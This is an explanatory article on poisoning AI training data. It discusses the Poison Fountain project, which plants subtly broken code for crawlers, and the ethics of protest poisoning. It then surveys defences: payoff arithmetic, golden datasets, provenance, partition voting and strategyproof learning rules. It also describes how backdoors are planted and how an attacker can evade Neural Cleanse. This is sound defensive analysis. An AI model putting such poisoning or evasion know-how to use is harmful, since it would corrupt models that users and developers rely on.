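In January 2026 the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to add links to poisoned material, including computer code with subtle errors. The links are meant to be followed by crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI developers. The people behind the project were anonymous, but their spokesman told The Register that there were five of them and that some worked for large American AI companies. They consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it. The Register linked the project to the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of different sizes.

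That finding doesn't support the plan very well, because a backdoor that produces gibberish is probably much easier to plant than a general weakness at programming. A model trained on code with scattered, unrelated errors also learns from all the correct code in the training set, so the effect of the errors probably depends far more on their share of the data. Developers can also run code to see whether it works before training on it. Nobody outside the project has reported how much of its material entered a training set, and no one has shown that the material made a model worse.

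Poison Fountain also has much less bargaining power than the artists. Its members aren't asking to be paid, and no developer could buy a licence to make them stop. The campaign might still raise costs for every developer that collects text from the web by forcing them to filter more. Those costs would fall hardest on universities and small companies, because the largest developers can most easily afford better filters. A campaign against powerful AI could therefore increase the largest developers' lead.

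### Is poisoning a legitimate protest?

The best argument for protest poisoning is that it resembles civil disobedience, which the philosopher John Rawls described as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. An illustrator may have asked companies not to use her work and found that they took it anyway. Suing them could cost more than she earns in years. If she alters her own pictures on her own website, she doesn't break into any system, may not be breaking the law, and does no harm to companies that respect her refusal.

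The comparison with people who sit down in a road is imperfect, because they want everyone to see them and accept that the police may arrest them. Nightshade's makers announced their tool and their reasons under their own names, but each altered picture works only if the developer doesn't notice the alteration. An anonymous project fits Rawls's description of civil disobedience even less well.

A more serious objection is that the harm falls on users, who didn't take anyone's pictures and usually can't tell what a model learned from. With Nightshade, the harm is small and easy to see. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat can try again or switch to another generator. With Poison Fountain, a programmer might accept a suggestion with a hidden error and put it into software for a hospital or a bank, leaking the records of people who may never have used a chatbot.

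A developer that trains on material without permission and sells the result shares the blame for the harm, but this doesn't excuse the person who poisoned the material. A restaurant that serves stolen food has a duty to check it, but someone who poisons food because he expects a restaurant to steal it is still at fault. Defenders of poisoning can reply that the developer is responsible, but it is less to blame for missing an alteration designed to be undetectable than for missing a crude one, so their argument is weakest when the poison is most effective.

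Poison Fountain's members might answer that a few software faults are acceptable if they help prevent a catastrophe. That argument has some force if they are right about the danger, but it also requires the poisoning to have a reasonable chance of slowing AI development, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that. Using Nightshade is easier to defend because it punishes a specific act, its effects are mostly visible, and a developer can avoid them by asking permission first.

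### Intent, and effects on trained models

There is strong evidence that people want to influence AI answers, including prompts that name the company to recommend, software sold openly and a contract filed with the American government. There is also direct evidence that some of these efforts changed answers, most clearly in the Chinese demonstration. But nobody has publicly shown that any of the companies, governments or protesters described here changed what a commercial model learned in training.

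Only the two protest projects explicitly target training. The smartwatch articles worked through retrieval and the buttons through memory. Dougan's remark and Clock Tower X's filing could refer to either training or retrieval. The protesters have therefore tried most openly to poison training data, though their reward depends least on how many people rely on the model. Sellers, whose reward depends on it most, have mainly used easier methods.

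Researchers could test for an effect on training more directly than the audits have. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots, whose answers may draw on both training and search. Researchers could repeat the questions with search turned off. If a model still repeated a detail that only the Pravda sites had published, and a model trained before those articles appeared did not, training would be the likely explanation. A developer could also train two small models on the same text, one with the network's articles and one without, and compare their answers.

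## How defenders can make poisoning less worthwhile

An operator can protect a model from people who want money by making an attack cost more than it is likely to earn, even if poisoning remains possible. In the payoff formula, R × s × v × p − C, the operator can try to reduce the number of unchecked decisions (R), the share affected (s) or the chance of success (p), or to raise the attacker's cost (C).

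At a billion decisions, the shoe seller expects to earn $50,000 from an attack that costs him $2,000. Suppose the operator halves the number of unchecked decisions, halves the share that the poison affects, cuts the attack's chance of success to a fifth and raises its cost to $3,000. Any one of these changes alone would leave the attack very profitable. Together they reduce his expected earnings to $2,500, so he loses $500. Several mediocre defences can therefore be enough to make an attack unprofitable, as long as a trick that defeats one doesn't also defeat the others. They help less against a government that puts a very high value on each affected decision, or a protester who doesn't care how much the attack costs.

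### Fewer unchecked decisions and a smaller affected share

The operator can reduce R by withdrawing a poisoned model quickly. The shoe seller needed four months to break even when shoppers followed the assistant in 10 million decisions a month. If the operator keeps the previous version and switches back to it after one month, the seller loses $1,500. Switching back only helps if someone notices the poisoning. Bursztein advises operators to set up controls in advance that let engineers delay or halt a classifier's decisions while they examine it.

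Human reviewers can concentrate on the decisions with the most at stake. If a lender's staff check every loan above $500, a fraudster can gain at most $500 from each unchecked approval instead of $5,000, and the number of decisions that must rely on the model for the attacker to break even rises from 40,000 to 400,000. Automatic checks against an independent source can do some of the reviewing, as Alber's knowledge graph did for medical answers.

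Bursztein also warns against letting user feedback trigger a penalty directly. If an app store removes any app that gets 1,000 complaints, a competitor can get a rival's app removed by submitting 1,000 complaints. Complaints alone are not enough if the store first checks whether they are authentic and looks for other evidence.

The operator can reduce s by not relying on a single model. Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other techniques. Bursztein recommends such combinations against evasion, but they should also limit the effect of poisoning, because the other components may still stop a message that the poisoned one would let through. They help much less if every component learns from the same user reports.

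### Caps, comparisons and a trusted test set

Bursztein proposes three measures against attackers who feed false labels to a classifier. The operator limits how much of the training data any small group can supply, compares the newly trained model with the old one, and releases the new model only if it passes a fixed test.

Suppose a spammer uses ten accounts to mark his advertisement as legitimate 100 times each, and honest users mark it as legitimate 50 times in total. The spammer supplies 95% of these labels. If the operator counts at most five labels from each account, the spammer supplies 50 of the 100 that count. The operator could instead give each further label from the same account less weight. If the second counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 100 labels from one account count as about 5.2 labels.

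The spammer can respond by getting more accounts. With a cap of five, he needs 200 accounts to supply 1,000 labels again. At an invented price of 50 cents per account, the extra 190 cost him $95. But his costs now depend on how many honest people take part. To match 50,000 honest labels, he would need 10,000 accounts, which would cost $5,000. Bursztein acknowledges that limits like this encourage people to create fake accounts and hijack computers. He calls the widespread use of such limits a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

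Caps on how many reports each person can contribute also discard honest work. Suppose one volunteer supplies 80 of the 100 spam reports a service receives in Faroese. If the operator counts only ten reports per person, it loses 70 of them, and the filter gets worse for everyone who writes in Faroese. The operator could exempt people it has come to trust, but attackers would then have a reason to steal those people's accounts.

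To compare the new model with the old one, the operator can run both on live traffic but act only on the old model's output, which Bursztein calls a dark launch. Engineers then study the cases where the two disagree. The operator could also release the new model to a small part of the traffic, or run both models on past data.

Comparing a new model with the old one doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, as an accuracy test does. Suppose a new shopping assistant disagrees with the old one in 0.5% of decisions for ordinary reasons, and poison changes another 0.01%. In 10 million decisions, there would be 50,000 ordinary disagreements and 1,000 caused by the poison. The total would look normal, but if engineers sorted the disagreements by brand, they might see that 1,000 decisions had switched from various brands to the same one. They would see nothing if the old model already had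 the same bias. An attacker could also work slowly, so that each version differed only slightly from the last. The operator would then need to compare new versions with one from a year or two earlier, and much of the difference would be legitimate.

Bursztein calls the fixed test a golden dataset, a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new model must classify accurately before release. Because the operator chooses and labels the items, an attacker who controls user reports can't change the test. A golden dataset should catch an attack like the dictionary spam that made SpamBayes reject ordinary mail. It is weaker against targeted poisoning because it covers only what somebody thought to include. It also needs regular additions as people's habits change. Bursztein doesn't report how many attacks on Gmail each measure stopped.

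### Records of where data came from

Provenance records show where each item in a dataset came from, when the developer collected it and who has changed it since. They help mainly after someone becomes suspicious. Ten comments praising the same shoes look ordinary among a million unrelated documents, but records might show that all ten came from accounts opened in the same week. The developer could then find everything else those accounts had posted and leave it out of the next training run.

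Cinà and colleagues recommend precautions from ordinary computer security. The operator should let only trusted people change or approve training data, and should log what each of them does so that it can identify a malicious user after an attack and remove his access. Cinà and colleagues also suggest collecting data from different places and at random times, so that an attacker can't save money by planting his reviews just before collection.

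File hashes stop the expired-domain attack, but they show only that an item has not changed since the developer recorded it. Neither hashes nor provenance records show that the item was accurate to begin with. If a company publishes a false article on its own website, the record of the article's origin will still be correct.

### Filters that remove rare but honest data

Many defences try to remove poison before training by filtering out unusual items. Cinà and colleagues explain that a poisoned example often has to differ a lot from others with the same label to change what the model learns. If attackers make their poison look more ordinary to avoid the filter, it usually has less effect, so the filter can weaken an attack even if it catches none of the poison.

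Unfortunately, most unusual items are legitimate. Suppose a dataset of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter removes 90% of the poison and 1% of everything else. It removes 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of what it discards is poison. The loss of legitimate documents is also unlikely to fall evenly. Unusual medical records, for example, include those of patients with rare diseases, and a model trained without them may work poorly for these patients, whose doctors most need help.

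People could review the removed documents and restore the honest ones. At a minute each, this would take about 170 hours for a dataset of a million medical records, which is reasonable, but it would take too long for a web-scale dataset thousands of times larger.

### Training many models and taking a vote

Filters and tests make successful poisoning less likely but offer no guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that does offer one. The method divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. The models then vote on the label for each new picture, and the label with the most votes wins.

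A hash of each item's own content decides which slice it goes into. Adding or removing one item therefore changes only one slice and can change only one model's vote. Suppose there are 50 models, and 35 of them call a picture a dog and 15 a parrot. The attacker closes the gap by two whenever he turns a dog vote into a parrot vote. After he adds nine poisoned pictures the result is at worst 26 to 24, and the answer is still "dog". In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer can't change as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

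(n₁ − n₂)/2

items, rounded down, or slightly fewer if a tie would go to the runner-up. Changing an existing item counts as two, because it is the same as removing the old version and adding a new one. The guarantee holds however clever the poison is, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works.

The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The fourth column gives the number of training pictures an attacker could add or remove while the method still guaranteed a correct answer for half of the test pictures.

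| Pictures | Training set | Models | Additions or removals tolerated | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |
| Animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| Animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |

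A model can learn something useful about digits from 20 or 50 examples, but animals and vehicles are harder to recognise. With 250 models, each learned from 200 pictures and was right only 35% of the time, so the votes were too divided to give much protection. Even the better version was wrong about nearly a third of the pictures, when networks trained on the whole dataset were already getting over 90% right. Few operators would accept that many mistakes every day to rule out an attack with nine pictures.

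The method works better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and needs only a few labelled examples of its own. With 1,000 models, accuracy on pictures of animals and vehicles was 89.02%, and the method tolerated 392 false labels. This would suit a company that pays strangers to label pictures it trusts, but not a spam filter, because spammers write the messages as well.

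According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no other method can improve on voting's protection by more than a constant factor, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

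Voting also makes large datasets harder to poison. If each model needs 1,000 examples, a dataset of 50,000 can support 50 models. A dataset of a million can support 1,000 models, which together would tolerate about 20 times as much poison. In Souly's experiments with ordinary training, by contrast, an attack using 250 poisoned documents worked regardless of the amount of clean data.

This defense would be hard to apply to a large language model, however. The guarantee covers at most half as many poisoned documents as there are models, so a developer would need at least 500 models to rule out an attack with 250 documents. Each model would learn from only a five-hundredth of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them to answer one question. It is also unclear how the models would vote on an essay, since no two would write the same one.

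### Learning rules that remove the reason to lie

Some researchers have tried to design learning rules under which participants gain nothing by lying. A simple mean doesn't meet this standard. Suppose five parties each report a number and an operator uses the mean as its estimate. Their honest numbers are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, so the mean is 12. If the last party wants the estimate to be 14, it can report 24, which raises the total from 60 to 70 and the mean to 14.

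If the operator uses the median, the middle number when all five are in order, the last party can't gain by lying, whatever the others report. The honest estimate is again 12. If the last party reports 24 or any larger number, 12 is still in the middle, and if it reports less than 12, the estimate moves away from 14.

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, extended this idea from single numbers to models that predict numbers. The mean minimises the sum of squared errors, and the median minimises the sum of absolute errors. They assumed that each party supplies the correct answer for one data point and wants the model to be accurate there. If the model minimises absolute errors, no party gains by lying, and no group can lie in a way that helps some members without hurting another. If the penalty grows faster than the error, as it does when errors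 are squared, there are almost always situations in which someone has a reason to lie. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, found a family of rules for fitting linear models with any number of input features, under which parties who can change only their reported answers gain nothing by lying.

Lying of this kind happens in ordinary businesses. Dekel and colleagues cite work on the fashion chain Zara, which used a model to decide how much stock to send each shop. The model learned partly from requests by shop managers, whose pay depended heavily on their shops' sales. The researchers who studied Zara believed managers often asked for more than they needed, especially when they thought a popular item might run out.

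The median fails if one party can pretend to be several. In the example, the last party could open two extra accounts and report its true number, 14, from all three. The median of 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 14 and 14 is 13. With four extra accounts, the median would be 14, the estimate the party wanted.

Cheating with false accounts is still harder than cheating by exaggeration. An attacker can distort a mean by exaggerating from one account, but moving a median takes more accounts than there are honest people on the other side. To move a median of 10,000 honest reports to any value they choose, the attacker would need more than 10,000 false accounts. A cap on each account's contributions and a median-like rule therefore both depend on how hard it is to open accounts.

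*False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) identifies which rules are safe even when accounts are free. Among rules that treat all accounts alike and always choose a value between the lowest and highest reports, the only safe ones start from a number that the operator fixed in advance. If that number lies between the lowest and highest reports, it becomes the estimate. Otherwise the estimate is the report closest to it. For example, if the operator fixes 11, one person reports 10 and a hundred report 14, the estimate is 11. An attacker can't gain by inventing people, but only because the number of people has almost no effect on the estimate.

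Even without false accounts, a party that supplies several data points may have a reason to lie. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which one party's true values are 1, 1 and 0, and another's are 0, 0 and 1. There are three of each, and the tie-breaking rule chooses 0. If the first party changes its 0 to a 1, the estimate becomes 1, which fits two of its three true values instead of one. They propose replacing each party's values with the single number that fits them best before taking the median. This removes the reason to lie, but the average error can be up to three times the lowest possible. They also prove that, without payments, no rule that removes the reason to lie can guarantee a smaller multiple. Charging each party for the errors that others suffer could solve the problem, but few websites could charge their users for a bad prediction, and groups can still cheat together.

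These rules are useful for simple estimates such as ratings and demand forecasts. They are much less useful for a chatbot, which learns from people who never agreed to report anything. The assumption about what people want also fits a shop manager better than the shoe seller, who wants the assistant to recommend his shoes to everyone, regardless of accuracy.

### When the attacker knows the defence

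Researchers have tested few poisoning defences against attackers who know how the defence works, which Cinà and colleagues consider a serious gap. One defence, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small change to pictures that makes a finished model misclassify them. If the model had the yellow-sticker backdoor, the search would probably find the sticker, whereas in a clean model it would find a scattered change to nearly every pixel. An attacker who knows this can add some correctly labelled pictures with stickers to the training data, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. A defence that fails once people know about it may still be worth having, but the operator shouldn't rely on keeping it secret.

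Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, studied how to choose a model that the attacker will be able to examine. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender chooses the settings w of a spam filter. The spammer then changes his messages, weighing benefit against cost as in strategic classification, so the resulting messages, D(w), depend on the filter. An ordinary filter minimises its errors on past messages, but the defender in this game chooses w to minimise

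L(w, D(w))

where L is the defender's loss, mainly from misclassified messages. The best filter is therefore the one that works best after the spammer has responded to it, even if another was more accurate on last year's mail.

They trained filters on 400 old messages at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections. In 80 comparisons with logistic regression, a standard method, the best version of their filter did significantly better 57 times and significantly worse five times. It also beat a filter designed for an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, by 48 to nine. Spammers want their messages delivered and don't particularly want the filter to fail in other ways, so a defence based on their actual motive can work better than one designed for the worst possible attacker.

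The advantage shrank with more training data, and the filter took much longer to train than logistic regression. Most of the filters performed about equally well on a collection that covered only a few months, when spammers had little time to change their methods.

When the cost of changing messages was low, the spammer in the model added about 15 words to each spam message and removed about 18. When the cost was very high, he added and removed fewer than one on average. These figures come from the model's equations, not from observations of spammers, but they show why raising C can help even if every attack remains possible.

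This game models evasion, because the spammer changes messages after training. A poisoner acts before training, but usually after the operator has committed to a way of collecting, filtering and testing data. If people know the model and how it learns, the operator should judge each defence by how an attacker would respond to it. A cap of five labels looks excellent when the operator tests it on last month's spammer with ten accounts, but much weaker against the spammer the operator will actually face, who has bought another 190.

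### Guidance, legal duties and deterrence

Companies may not pay for these defences if other people suffer most of the harm. Governments have so far relied largely on advice, such as *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA published with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reports that the guidance lists three main risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data that can happen without an attacker. The guidance recommends controls for four phases of a system's life.

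CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, which creates no legal duty.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The law counts most models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so these requirements would cover the lender in the earlier examples, but they wouldn't normally cover a shopping assistant or spam filter.

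These duties don't apply yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even once they apply, "where appropriate" is very open to interpretation, and the article of the law that sets out these duties doesn't specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand.

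Punishing attackers raises C directly. Suppose the shoe seller faces a $1 million fine and has a 1% chance of getting caught. His expected fine is $10,000, which raises his total costs from $2,000 to $12,000 and his break-even reliance from 40 million decisions to 240 million. If his chance of getting caught is one in 10,000, the fine adds only $100. The lower chance may be more realistic for subtle poisoning, since the operator has to notice the attack, trace it and show that someone meant to change the model. Nobody has publicly identified the people who sent false samples to the antivirus companies. A government that poisons a foreign company's model also has little to fear from the courts in the company's country.

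Bursztein advises against assuming that whoever benefits from an attack is responsible for it, since attackers also buy fake likes for innocent people. If the shopping assistant's operator made punishment easier by removing any brand that benefits from planted reviews, without proving who wrote them, the shoe seller could plant obviously fake praise for a competitor's shoes instead of his own to get the competitor removed.
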